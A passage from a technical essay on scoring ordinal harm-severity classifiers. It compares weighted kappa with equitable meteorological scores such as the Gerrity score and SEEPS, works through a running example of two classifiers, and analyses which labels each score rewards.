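A mislabels all ten severe items, for a total quadratic penalty of 16 points. Eight are one level off and add 1 point each, and the two that A labels minor add 4 each. B's penalty is 14 points lower than A's on the severe items but 185 points higher on the safe ones. The largest penalty from any single cell in either table comes from the ten safe items that B labels severe. They add 10 × 9 = 90 points, the same as all 60 of A's errors combined.

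B's larger expected disagreement partly offsets this, but not enough to change the ranking. That ranking depends on the 900 safe items and would reverse on a test set with equal numbers of items at each severity level.

Weighted kappa penalizes A's misses lightly because they are close to the correct grade. If A labelled all ten severe items safe, its quadratic kappa would drop from 0.797 to 0.605, below B's 0.635. Its linear kappa would drop only to 0.650, above B's 0.595. An evaluator who worries mainly about severe harm passing as safe therefore has some reason to prefer quadratic weights.

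Linear kappa is also a weighted average of ordinary two-class kappas, one for each boundary on the scale, a result that Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, credits partly to Vanbelle and Albert. Each two-class kappa treats everything below its boundary as one class and everything above as the other. Its weight is proportional to the disagreement expected by chance at that boundary.

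| Boundary | A: kappa | A: weight | B: kappa | B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / minor | 0.791 | 0.681 | 0.635 | 0.615 |
| Minor / serious | 0.707 | 0.281 | 0.565 | 0.291 |
| Serious / severe | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.424 | 0.094 |

A scores zero at the top boundary, but that boundary carries less than 4% of the weight in A's score, compared with over 9% in B's. A never uses the label "severe", so its guesser doesn't either. This lowers the expected disagreement at that boundary, so failing there counts for less when a classifier avoids the label.

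### Heavier weights, higher scores

Quadratic weights usually give a higher value than linear ones, and linear weights a higher value than none. The last three rows here are medical examples that Warrens took from the literature:

| Data | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.797 |
| Classifier B | 0.549 | 0.595 | 0.635 |
| Repeated tests for papillomavirus | 0.675 | 0.761 | 0.830 |
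| Recovery after brain injury | 0.689 | 0.735 | 0.788 |
| Stability of atopic disease | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.748 |

Quadratic weights usually give a higher score than linear weights because most raters beat guessing by more at large distances than at small ones. A makes 50 errors of one level, 10 of two levels and none of three, while its guesser would make 116, 62 and 9. Quadratic weights emphasize distant errors more, and those are where A improves most on guessing. van Oest (2023), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, treats the penalty as distance raised to a power, which is 1 for linear weights and 2 for quadratic weights. The score rises with the power if the ratio of observed to expected errors falls as distance grows, though a few exceptions don't necessarily reverse this. In 19 of 20 published tables that van Oest cites, quadratic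 weights gave the higher value.

If no error exceeds one level, the increase is certain, as Warrens proved in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (2012). A small example comes from Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a paper on governing AI systems while they run rather than while developers train them. Ansari rated 20 technical mechanisms for readiness on a four-point scale, and an engineer independently rated seven of them again. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. The published values fit one set of ratings, in which Ansari gave five 1s, one 2 and one 3, and the engineer gave three 1s, three 2s and one 3. From these the whole calculation follows:

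| Weights | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14/49 | 30/49 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 14/49 | 38/49 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 14/49 | 54/49 | 0.74 |

The disagreement expected by chance increases, but the observed disagreement is the same in every row because a one-level error counts as one penalty point under all three schemes.

On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement in this example is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with either set of weights. Ansari chose quadratic weights before comparing any ratings, gives all three values in an appendix, and warns there that agreement on one more mechanism would have raised 0.74 to 0.87. That is good practice, but the abstract reports only the 0.74. Van Oest warns that researchers can pick lenient weights to inflate their agreement, and recommends choosing weights before data collection.

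The bands can't mean the same thing for every weighting. B's agreement is "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones, and the papillomavirus tests move from "substantial" to "almost perfect". In *Effect of Weighting Schemes on Weighted Kappa Coefficients in Multi-Rater Agreement Studies*, Yilmaz analyses three evaluators' ratings of 765 heart patients and gets values from 0.259 ("fair") to 0.418 ("moderate"), depending on the coefficient and the weights. Warrens suggests stricter bands for quadratic kappa than for the unweighted version, but these still wouldn't be based on how the classifier will be used. A has "substantial" agreement under all three versions, yet it never labels anything severe.

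### More levels on the scale

Weighted kappa also depends on how finely the scale divides harm, which is the subject of Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*. According to Warrens, they showed that quadratic kappa tends to increase with the number of categories. Merging levels in A's table gives a more mixed picture:

| Levels | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
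|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, harmful | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Safe, minor, serious or worse | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.808 |
| Safe, minor, serious, severe | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.797 |

With two levels, every error spans the same distance, so the weights make no difference. Each time a level is split, new errors become possible. Unweighted kappa penalises each of these in full, while quadratic kappa gives little weight to confusion between neighbouring levels on a longer scale. A's quadratic kappa rises at the first split and falls slightly at the second, which adds a level that A never uses. B's also rises and falls, from 0.635 to 0.646 and back to 0.635. A quadratic kappa of 0.80 on a seven-level scale for agent behaviour is therefore hard to compare with 0.80 on a three-level scale for text, even if the items were equally difficult.

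### Correct labels that make no difference

Warrens's paradoxical results concern cases where quadratic kappa does not depend on exact agreement. In the three tables summarised below, two raters use a three-level scale. The tables differ only in the number of items that both raters put in the middle level.

| Both say "middle" | All items | Exact agreement | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
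| 0 | 29 | 44.8% | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 50 | 68.0% | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 84.0% | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

Warrens proves that this happens on any scale with an odd number of levels if one rater uses the lowest and highest levels equally often, the second-lowest and second-highest equally often, and so on. That rater's mean is the middle level, so the expected disagreement in the formula for $\kappa_q$ is the sum of the two raters' average squared distances from the middle. An item that both raters place at the middle level adds nothing to the total observed or expected disagreement, so the ratio of the two disagreements does not change.

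The running example, with 900 safe items and 10 severe ones, is far from meeting this condition. But a test set with equal numbers of items at each of three or five levels, which an evaluator might build to get enough severe cases, meets it exactly. Deleting every correctly labelled middle item from such a test set would leave quadratic kappa unchanged.

Warrens gives another pair of tables, each with 30 items, in which quadratic kappa is 0 although the raters agree on 10% of items in the first and 67% in the second. Linear kappa is −0.136 and 0.198, respectively. In both tables, whether the second rater chooses the low or the high end is unrelated to which end the first rater prefers, so the covariance is zero. The 0 correctly shows that the ratings are uncorrelated, but it is badly misleading about agreement in the second table, where the raters agree on the middle level 17 times. *Functional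 Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) makes the general point that weighted kappa is so close to Pearson's correlation that it can't establish whether two classifiers are independent. A quadratic kappa of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is guessing, although guessing does score 0 on average.

Warrens concludes that anyone who wants a single index of agreement on an ordinal scale should use linear weights. The examples support this if the goal is exact agreement, but they don't show that linear kappa is any better at detecting when a classifier misses severe harm.

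### Distances the scale does not supply

Weighted kappa needs a number for every gap between levels, and numbering the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 is only one way to set those gaps. In the next table, the labels of A and B stay the same and only the values of the levels change. The penalty is either the difference between two values or the square of that difference.

| Values of the four levels | A: linear | B: linear | A: quadratic | B: quadratic |
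|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.737 | 0.595 | 0.797 | 0.635 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.759 | 0.610 | 0.808 | 0.645 |
| 0, 1, 3, 10 | 0.621 | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.546 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.353 | 0.467 | 0.185 | 0.461 |

If each level of harm is ten times as bad as the one before, B scores higher under both versions. That assumption seems no less reasonable than equal steps on a scale that runs from discomfort to mass casualties. Warrens writes that the different weighted kappas measure the same thing to a different extent, which holds fairly well for the standard weights on three levels. Here, though, which classifier scores higher depends on the values chosen for the levels of harm.

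Some weighting schemes take the distances between levels from the data. Ridit weights, which Yilmaz discusses, replace each level's number with its position in the cumulative distribution of labels. This avoids inventing a spacing, but it works poorly when harm is rare. With the running example's base rates, the four levels would sit at 0.45, 0.93, 0.975 and 0.995, so confusing minor with severe harm would carry almost no penalty compared with confusing safe with minor.

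Researchers can also state the distances openly. Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues (2026), in *PrivDev*, asked nine people to check 79 matches between types of personal data and categories in a privacy vocabulary. They valued "correct" at 1, "too narrow" at 2/3, "too broad" at 1/2 and "wrong" at 0. They put "too broad" below "too narrow" because an overly broad category could hide a legal duty. Readers can easily inspect this reasoning and see its weakness. "Too narrow" and "too broad" are only 1/6 apart, so two annotators who contradict each other about the direction of an error count as nearly agreeing.

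### Weights for scales with an absence level

Cicchetti's weights for scales with an absence level make the step out of that level larger than the others. On a scale of absent, moderate and severe, the penalty is 1 for confusing moderate with severe, 2 for confusing absent with moderate, and 3 for confusing absent with severe. These are linear weights with the first step doubled. Warrens notes that researchers have largely ignored these weights and mostly use quadratic ones, even on scales with an absence level.

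Cicchetti's version can be higher or lower than linear kappa, depending on whether the raters separate absence from presence better or worse than they separate the grades of presence. It is 0.744 for the papillomavirus tests, where linear kappa is 0.761, and 0.741 for recovery after brain injury, where linear kappa is 0.735.

The second row of the table of values extends the idea to four levels, placed at 0, 2, 3 and 4. Its linear scores are 0.759 for A and 0.610 for B, a slightly wider gap than before. The wider gap is awkward because a natural reason for the double step is that harm labelled safe may get no response at all, and A labels 18 harmful items safe while B labels only 7. But the double step also raises the penalty for labelling a safe item harmful, which B does 80 times and A does 20 times.

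### One price for under-calling and over-calling

Linear, quadratic and Cicchetti's weights all charge the same for an error in either direction. To isolate the effect, take two classifiers that label the 1,000 items perfectly except for ten of them:

| The ten errors | Quadratic points | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten severe items labelled safe | 90 | 0.880 | 0.783 |
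| Ten safe items labelled severe | 90 | 0.901 | 0.844 |

One classifier lets every severe item through and the other wastes some staff time on ten false alarms, yet their penalties are identical. The second scores slightly higher only because it uses the label "severe" more often, which makes the random guesser it is compared with worse. Most operators would see a bigger difference between the two classifiers than the gap of 0.02 or 0.06 in their scores.

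The formula doesn't require symmetric penalties. With linear weights, if under-calls are penalized three times as heavily as over-calls, A still leads B by 0.724 to 0.714. If they are penalized four times as heavily, B leads by 0.743 to 0.721. The evaluator then has to defend a specific ratio between the penalties for missed harm and false alarms, which the standard weights implicitly set at one to one.

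### Weighted agreement as a score for classifiers

Most of this literature concerns two raters of equal standing. Yilmaz and Demirhan (2023), in *Weighted kappa measures for ordinal multi-class classification performance*, asked how well such measures work for evaluating classifiers when some levels are much more common than others. They combined five kappa-like measures with six weighting schemes and compared them with mainstream scores such as F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, 37 metrics in all. They used synthetic confusion matrices in one study and real datasets in another to test how reliable each metric was and whether it picked up subtle differences between ordinal classifiers. Overall, they favoured the weighted version of Scott's pi, which they found useful, sensitive to small differences and reliable under general conditions.

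Weighted pi computes expected disagreement from pooled label totals instead of separate ones. With quadratic weights, its denominator is $\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2$, so it gives a biased classifier a slightly lower score than weighted kappa does. The difference is tiny in the running example, where quadratic pi is 0.797 for A and 0.631 for B, and linear pi is 0.737 for A and 0.591 for B.

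The chance model can matter far more than this. Bernbeck and colleagues applied the same squared distances to the same judgments and got 0.25 with Krippendorff's alpha and 0.88 with AC2, the weighted form of Gwet's AC1. For the ten matches that involved specially protected data, alpha was 0.06 and AC2 was still 0.88. Yilmaz and Demirhan's preference for pi over its relatives is therefore a substantive choice. But a score that is sensitive to small differences doesn't necessarily weight them correctly. Weighted pi, like weighted kappa, ranks A above B because 900 safe items outweigh ten severe ones.

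## Equal scores for every constant answer: the Gandin–Murphy and Gerrity scores

Weighted kappa needs distances between severity levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't supply. In 1992 two meteorologists, Gandin and Murphy, started instead from the requirement that a score give no advantage to any constant forecast, and worked out which rewards and penalties meet it. In the same year Gerrity published a simple formula for ordered levels. The Gerrity score calculates every penalty from the base rates, and classifier B scores well above classifier A on it.

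### Two conditions, and the one that kappa fails

Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability revisited*, split Gandin and Murphy's definition of an equitable score into two conditions:

- Equal baselines: every constant forecast and every random forecast gets the same expected score, usually 0.
- Fixed weights: the score is a weighted sum of the cells of the contingency table, and the weights may depend on the base rates but on nothing else in the table.

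All guessers should have the same expected score, however often they say "harmful". Suppose instead that a guesser who says "harmful" 10% of the time has a lower expected score than one who says it 90% of the time. A classifier that says "harmful" 10% of the time and has a little skill may then score below the second guesser. Its developers could raise its score by making it ignore the content and guess "harmful" 90% of the time. Accuracy has this flaw, which is why B lost to a classifier that always answers "safe".

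Kappa has equal baselines, since a constant classifier gets exactly 0 and random labelling gets 0 on average, but it fails the condition of fixed weights. It divides the share of errors by $1 - P_e$, and $P_e$ depends on how often the classifier uses each label. On the same test set, the divisor is 0.187 for A and 0.248 for B, so the same mistake lowers A's score by about a third more than B's.

Hogan and colleagues think the fixed weights can be dropped. They suspect that Gandin and Murphy included them mainly to narrow the search, and they argue that the benefits of equitability all come from equal baselines. If equitability requires only equal baselines, kappa is equitable too. Fixed weights still have a practical advantage, because an evaluator can publish one table of weights for a test set and apply it to every classifier.

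A score called "equitable" does not necessarily meet either condition. Gilbert's tornado score of 1884, which meteorologists now call the equitable threat score, gives constant forecasts 0. But Hogan and colleagues show that random forecasts get a positive score on average, which drops below 0.01 only with more than about 30 forecasts. With thousands of items, the difference from 0 is negligible.

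### Two classes leave only the Peirce score

With two classes, the conditions settle almost everything. Let $p$ be the base rate of harmful items, $H$ the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and $F$ the share of safe items that it flags. The four cells of the table, as shares of all items, are $pH$, $p(1-H)$, $(1-p)F$ and $(1-p)(1-F)$. For a given $p$, any weighted sum of them with fixed weights has the form

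$$S = u + vH + wF$$

A classifier that always answers "safe" has $H = F = 0$, so a score of 0 requires $u = 0$. One that always answers "harmful" has $H = F = 1$, so a score of 0 also requires $v + w = 0$. A perfect classifier has $H = 1$ and $F = 0$, so a score of 1 requires $v = 1$, and therefore $w = -1$. The result is the Peirce score, $S = H - F$.

A different baseline $S_0$ or scale gives the score $S_0 + f(p)(H - F)$, where $f$ can be any positive function. Every such score ranks classifiers on a given test set in the same order as the Peirce score.

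Kappa is also a multiple of the Peirce score when there are two classes, but the multiplier depends on the classifier. If $s$ is the share of items that the classifier flags,

$$\kappa = \frac{2p(1-p)}{p + s - 2ps}\,(H - F)$$

The fraction equals 1 when the classifier flags exactly as many items as are harmful. At the boundary between safe and minor, 10% of the items are harmful. A flags 10.2%, so its kappa of 0.791 is only slightly below its Peirce score of 0.798. B flags 17.3%, so its kappa of 0.635 is about a quarter below its Peirce score of 0.841.

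### An average over the boundaries

With more levels, the Gandin–Murphy conditions leave more of the rewards undetermined. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), an evaluation of flare warnings in Japan, writes these conditions as equations for a matrix of rewards, with one entry for each pair of reference and predicted levels. Every constant forecast must score 0, a perfect forecast must score 1, and the matrix must be symmetric. A symmetric matrix for four levels has ten different entries. The four constant classifiers and the perfect classifier give one equation each, so five entries remain free. Gandin and Murphy also wanted correct labels to score higher than wrong ones and large errors to score lower than small ones, but these requirements only narrow the choice of matrix.

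Gerrity's solution is to divide a scale with $q$ levels into two classes at each of its $q - 1$ boundaries, as linear weighted kappa does, and take the plain average of the Peirce scores at those boundaries. This average, the Gerrity score, meets both conditions. A constant classifier puts every item on the same side of any boundary, so $H$ and $F$ are equal there and each Peirce score is 0. The weights in each Peirce score depend only on the base rates, so the weights in their average do too.

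For the running example, the calculation looks like this:

| Boundary | A: $H$ | A: $F$ | A: Peirce | B: $H$ | B: $F$ | B: Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / minor | 0.820 | 0.022 | 0.798 | 0.930 | 0.089 | 0.841 |
| Minor / serious | 0.700 | 0.010 | 0.690 | 0.875 | 0.046 | 0.829 |
| Serious / severe | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.019 | 0.781 |
| Average (Gerrity) | | | 0.496 | | | 0.817 |

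This reverses the ranking by kappa and weighted kappa, which both put A ahead.

Linear weighted kappa and the Gerrity score average over the same three boundaries but differ in two ways. Linear kappa averages kappas, while Gerrity averages Peirce scores. Linear kappa also gives the top boundary less than 4% of the weight in A's score, while Gerrity gives it a third. Changing either one from linear kappa's method to Gerrity's is enough to reverse the ranking and put B ahead. With equal weights, the boundary kappas average 0.499 for A and 0.541 for B, and with linear kappa's weights, the Peirce scores average 0.737 and 0.832.

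B's result at the top boundary is somewhat suspect. B labels 27 items severe and is wrong about 19 of them, but those errors lower its Peirce score by only 0.019, because the false alarm rate divides them by 990 items. Staff who have to read all 27 items would probably give the errors more weight. JWGFVR warns that for rare events the Peirce score depends unduly on the hit rate, and suggests it may be more useful for frequent ones.

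### A matrix of rewards

The Gerrity score can also reward each item separately, which shows what a single label is worth. Write $P_k$ for the cumulative base rate, the share of items at level $k$ or below. In the running example $P_1 = 0.90$, $P_2 = 0.96$ and $P_3 = 0.99$. Let

$$D_k = \frac{1 - P_k}{P_k}$$

be the odds that an item lies above boundary $k$. If one of the two labels is level $i$ and the other is level $j$, with $i \le j$, the reward is

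$$g_{ij} = \frac{1}{q-1}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\frac{1}{D_k} \;-\; (j-i) \;+\; \sum_{k=j}^{q-1} D_k\Bigr)$$

Each boundary contributes one term to an item's reward. The term is $1/D_k$ if both labels lie above the boundary, $D_k$ if both lie below it, and $-1$ if the boundary separates them. When few items lie above the boundary, $1/D_k$ is large and $D_k$ is small. The Gerrity score is the average reward per item.

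| Reference label | Predicted safe | Predicted minor | Predicted serious | Predicted severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.054 | −0.316 | −0.663 | −1.000 |
| Minor | −0.316 | 3.017 | 2.670 | 2.333 |
| Serious | −0.663 | 2.670 | 11.003 | 10.667 |
| Severe | −1.000 | 2.333 | 10.667 | 44.000 |

To check a constant classifier, multiply its column by the base rates and add up:

- Always "safe": 0.0489 − 0.0190 − 0.0199 − 0.0100 = 0
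- Always "minor": −0.2845 + 0.1810 + 0.0801 + 0.0233 = 0, apart from rounding
- Always "serious": −0.5970 + 0.1602 + 0.3301 + 0.1067 = 0
- Always "severe": −0.9000 + 0.1400 + 0.3200 + 0.4400 = 0

Someone who labels at random, without looking at the items, is in effect switching between constant classifiers, so the expected score is again 0.

These zeros are exact only if the base rates in the matrix match those of the items. Evaluators can take the base rates from the test set or from a longer record, and forecasters have done both. Kluepfel's slides from 2004 describe how the US National Weather Service came to compute its matrix from whatever sample a user requested, and list a return to long-term climatology as an open question.

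The diagonal shows where a perfect classifier's score of 1 comes from. The 900 safe items contribute 0.049 and the ten severe items contribute 0.440. In accuracy, the same two groups contribute 0.900 and 0.010.

### What each error costs

Calling a severe item safe lowers the score far more than calling a safe item severe, even though the reward matrix is symmetric and both errors earn −1. A correct label earns 44 for a severe item but only 0.054 for a safe one, so compared with the correct label, the first error lowers the score by 45 and the second by 1.054. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, describe the Gandin–Murphy scores as penalising under-prediction and over-prediction equally. That holds for the −1 entries, but not once the missed reward is counted. Taggart and Loveday make the general point in their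 later paper that a symmetric matrix with unequal entries on the diagonal is equivalent to one with unequal penalties.

Those penalties have a simpler formula than the rewards, and equal baselines nearly determine it. Take a single boundary $k$, and suppose that every under-call across it costs $u$ and every over-call costs $o$. A classifier that always answers below the boundary makes an error on a share $1 - P_k$ of the items and pays $u(1 - P_k)$ per item on average. One that always answers above it pays $o\,P_k$. Equal baselines require these to be the same, so

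$$\frac{u}{o} = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_k}$$

This ratio is 9 at the boundary between safe and minor, 24 at the next and 99 at the top. Only the overall size of the penalties is left to choose. Gerrity gives the boundaries equal shares, so that a constant classifier pays $1/(q-1)$ at each of them. The penalties are then

$$u_k = \frac{1}{(q-1)(1 - P_k)}, \qquad o_k = \frac{1}{(q-1)\,P_k}$$

The penalty for an error that crosses several boundaries is the sum of the penalties at each one, and the Gerrity score is 1 minus the average penalty per item. With four levels, the penalties for an under-call are 3.33 at the lowest boundary, 8.33 at the middle one and 33.33 at the top, which add up to 45.0. The penalties for an over-call at the same boundaries are 0.370, 0.347 and 0.337, which add up to 1.05.

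The next table gives the penalty for every kind of error, followed by the total that each classifier pays on the items in that row:

| Reference label | As safe | As minor | As serious | As severe | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 9.1 | 43.4 |
| Minor | 3.33 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 51.7 | 26.2 |
| Serious | 11.67 | 8.33 | 0 | 0.34 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| Severe | 45.00 | 41.67 | 33.33 | 0 | 350.0 | 66.7 |
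| Total | | | | | 504.2 | 183.0 |

Dividing the totals by 1,000 items and subtracting each result from 1 gives 0.496 and 0.817 again. Ten severe items account for 350 of A's 504 penalty points, although A labels none of them safe. Under quadratic kappa, the same ten items account for 16 of A's 90 penalty points.

B's 80 false alarms on safe items decided the comparison under weighted kappa. They now lower its score slightly more than labelling five serious items minor would. If A had correctly labelled one additional severe item instead of calling it serious, its score would have risen by 0.033. A classifier would have to correct 90 safe items it had labelled minor to gain as much.

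### SEEPS, LEPSCAT and other equitable scores

Weather services use a close relative of the Gerrity score to check rainfall forecasts. *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP* (numerical weather prediction) introduced it as SEEPS, or "stable equitable error in probability space". SEEPS sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. Dry means no more than 0.2 mm, and the boundary between light and heavy rain is set for each place so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. These categories are ordered like a severity scale whose lowest level means absence.

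SEEPS is the three-level Gerrity score written as a penalty, so 0 is perfect and a constant forecast has an expected score of 1. Taggart and Loveday interpret it as regret, the difference between an all-knowing forecaster's reward and the actual forecaster's. If we merge serious and severe in the running example to leave three levels, SEEPS is 0.256 for A and 0.165 for B, and the Gerrity scores are 0.744 and 0.835. B still leads, but A's Gerrity score has risen by half because the merger removes the boundary between serious and severe, which A never crosses.

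Taggart and Loveday also show that any set of weights on the boundaries gives an equitable score, as long as the ratio of penalties at each boundary stays at $P_k/(1-P_k)$. One natural choice is to make the two penalties at each boundary add up to 1, so an under-call is penalized by $P_k$ and an over-call by $1 - P_k$. A boundary's share of the score is then proportional to $P_k(1 - P_k)$, which gives rare levels less influence than the Gerrity score does. When all levels are equally common, this score is equivalent to an equitable version of the Heidke score that Barnston proposed in 1992.

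LEPSCAT, from 1996, is equitable, but its penalties don't add up across boundaries. With three equally common levels, the penalty is 3/9 for calling the middle level lowest and 9/9 for calling the top level middle, but 15/9, not 12/9, for calling the top level lowest. LEPSCAT is derived from a score for continuous quantities such as temperature that measures errors on the scale of cumulative probability. For each pair of categories, it averages that score over all pairs of values, one from each category. Its inventors printed matrices only for three and five equally common categories. Taggart and Loveday supplied a general formula in 2026, and suggest that the lack of one helps explain why forecasters preferred the Gerrity score.

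With the base rates of the running example, LEPSCAT scores one wrong answer higher than the right one. A serious item receives 1.824 if the classifier labels it serious and 1.852 if the classifier labels it severe. LEPSCAT therefore seems a poor choice for severity levels as uneven as these.

The four-level Peirce score, which compared accuracy with that of a random guesser, also meets both conditions, because its weights depend only on the base rates. But it ignores how far apart the levels are. The penalty for labelling an item of level $i$ as $j$ is proportional to $1 - p_i + p_j$, so before rescaling, the penalty for a safe item is 0.16 if it is labelled minor and only 0.11 if it is labelled severe. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Multicategorical Skill Scores*, a guide for users of forecast-checking software, recommends the Gerrity score on the grounds that the general forms of the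 Heidke and Peirce scores don't properly penalise errors among more than two options.

All four scores put B first, though by very different margins. LEPSCAT is rescaled here so that a perfect classifier gets 1:

| Equitable score | A | B | Cost of severe as safe, relative to safe as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrity | 0.496 | 0.817 | 43 times |
| Boundaries weighted by $P_k(1-P_k)$ | 0.711 | 0.833 | 19 times |
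| LEPSCAT | 0.791 | 0.845 | 10 times |
| Four-level Peirce | 0.684 | 0.735 | 17 times |

Equal baselines are enough to rank B above A in all four cases, but they don't determine A's exact score. The value of 0.496 depends on Gerrity's decision to give every boundary an equal share as well as on A's performance.

### Livezey's case against the Heidke score

Robert Livezey of the US National Weather Service helped establish the Gerrity score's reputation. In *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative* (2004), he urged the service's Climate Prediction Center to adopt it for seasonal forecasts in place of a modified Heidke score. He argued that the Heidke score had nearly every fault a score for ordered categories can have. Forecasters could manipulate it in several ways, it was inconsistent with related scores, and its rewards and penalties did not depend on the size of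 the error or the difficulty of the forecast. He wrote that the Gerrity score had none of these faults "for practical purposes" and was easy to compute.

The Center had replied that the Heidke score was familiar and had a long history. Livezey answered that the Gerrity score could be calculated for all archived forecasts, that the Center's professional partners would easily understand it, and that its customers generally didn't understand the Heidke score anyway.

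Much of this also applies to kappa. Weighted kappa can account for the size of an error, but it still gives the same credit for recognising one of ten severe items as for one of 900 safe ones. The complaint about manipulation applies less well, because it concerned a modified version of the score, and ordinary kappa already gives constant and random labelling a score of zero.

Livezey's recommendation was also for forecasts where Gerrity's formula gives much milder penalties. With the three equally common levels typical of seasonal forecasts, the penalties run from 0.75 to 2.25, and the penalty for calling the top level lowest is the same as for calling the lowest level top. With the severity levels of the running example, the same formula gives penalties from 0.34 to 45.

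### Prices that come from frequency

The penalty of 45 for calling a severe item safe depends only on the number of levels and the cumulative base rates. It doesn't reflect a judgment about harm, and any other four-level scale with the same base rates would give the same penalty.

Suppose a developer reverses the base rates by testing the same classifier on hostile material, of which 10 items are safe, 30 minor, 60 serious and 900 severe. The penalty for calling a severe item safe is now 1.05, and the penalty for calling a safe item severe is 45, although the definition of severe harm and the damage that a missed item would do have stayed the same. Likewise, if severe items fell from ten in a thousand to one in a thousand, with the boundaries below unchanged, the penalty for calling a severe item serious would be 333 instead of 33.

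For some operators the penalties would still be about right. METplus describes a user who can pay a fixed cost to protect against an event or risk a larger loss if it happens. The value of a forecast to that user equals its Peirce score when the ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate. The Gerrity score in the running example is thus the average value to three operators, one for each severity boundary. From the lowest boundary (minor or worse) to the highest, their costs of acting are a tenth, a twenty-fifth and a hundredth of the harm that acting would prevent. An operator might well think that a missed severe item is 99 times as bad as a needless review, but it would be a coincidence if the share of severe items in the test set matched that judgment.

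Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, who work on public weather warnings in Australia, object that these scores ignore the consequences of misses and false alarms for the people who receive the warnings. They add that a forecaster can't know the penalty for an error when issuing the forecast, because it depends on how often each category turns out to occur. In their view, such scores seem designed to find signs of skill in an existing table when there is no information about how anyone decided on the forecasts. An outside researcher who has only a developer's published contingency table is in much that position, but the developer has information about how the classifier assigns labels. A further problem is that the score changes which labels a classifier should give.

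Taggart and Loveday question giving every constant answer the same score, and suggest that the best constant answer for the application may be a more meaningful baseline. No constant answer shows any ability to tell one item from another, but some fit the base rates better than others. In the running example, the Gerrity score gives 0 both to always answering "safe", which lets 100 harmful items through, and to always answering "severe", which treats 900 harmless items as emergencies. Their labels are off by a total of 150 and 2,850 levels, respectively.

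## The labelling habits that each score rewards

People use scores to build classifiers as well as to grade finished ones. Developers try several versions, prompts or probability thresholds and keep whichever scores highest, so the score influences the labels. Many classifiers can give a probability for each severity level, and a rule then turns those probabilities into one label. A developer who picks that rule to maximise the Gerrity score can end up with a classifier that labels an item severe when it has a 1.5% chance of being severe and an 88% chance of being safe.

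### Best responses

Suppose a classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that 5% of the items it gives a 5% chance of being serious are serious. Each label it could choose then has an expected penalty, which is the average of the label's penalties at each possible true level, weighted by the probabilities of those levels. The best response to a score is the label with the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call this the Bayes rule or Bayes act.

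Accuracy penalises all errors equally, so the best label is the most probable level. If the penalty is the number of levels between the label and the true level, the best label is the median, the first level at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. If the penalty is the square of that number, the best label is the level nearest the mean.

A forecaster who doesn't know which score will be used can do worse than someone who knows nothing about the subject. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people predicting a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the prices arose always stated the true mean, a pessimist always said 0.05, and an optimist always said 5. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. When the statistician knew which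 error would be used and gave the best forecast for it, the statistician had the lowest error on both measures, with an absolute error of 0.86.

Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific feature of the forecaster's beliefs, such as the mean. Meteorologists call such a request a directive. A scoring function is consistent with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score. The equivalent for forecasters who state probabilities instead of a single value is a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating probabilities they don't believe, and strictly proper if stating any others gives them a worse expected score.

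Even a rubric that defines "minor" and "serious" carefully rarely includes a rule for labelling an item that is 60% likely to be minor and 40% likely to be serious. If the developer tunes the classifier on a score, that score determines which label the item gets.

### Severe at a probability of 1.5%

Take an item with probabilities of 0.88 for safe, 0.07 for minor, 0.035 for serious and 0.015 for severe. In the running example, where the base rates are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, it looks slightly worse than the average item. It has a 12% chance of lying above the lowest boundary, a 5% chance of lying above the middle one and a 1.5% chance of lying above the top one. Multiplying these chances, or their complements, by the Gerrity penalties for under-calling and over-calling gives the following expected penalties, rounded to three decimals:

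| Label | Lowest boundary | Middle boundary | Top boundary | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 1.317 |
| Minor | 0.326 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 1.243 |
| Serious | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.500 | 1.156 |
| Severe | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.987 |

Under the skill score, "severe" is the best label for the item and "safe" is the worst. "Safe" is the best label for the same item under accuracy, and also under penalties based on the number of levels by which a label is wrong or the square of that number.

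### Crossing points

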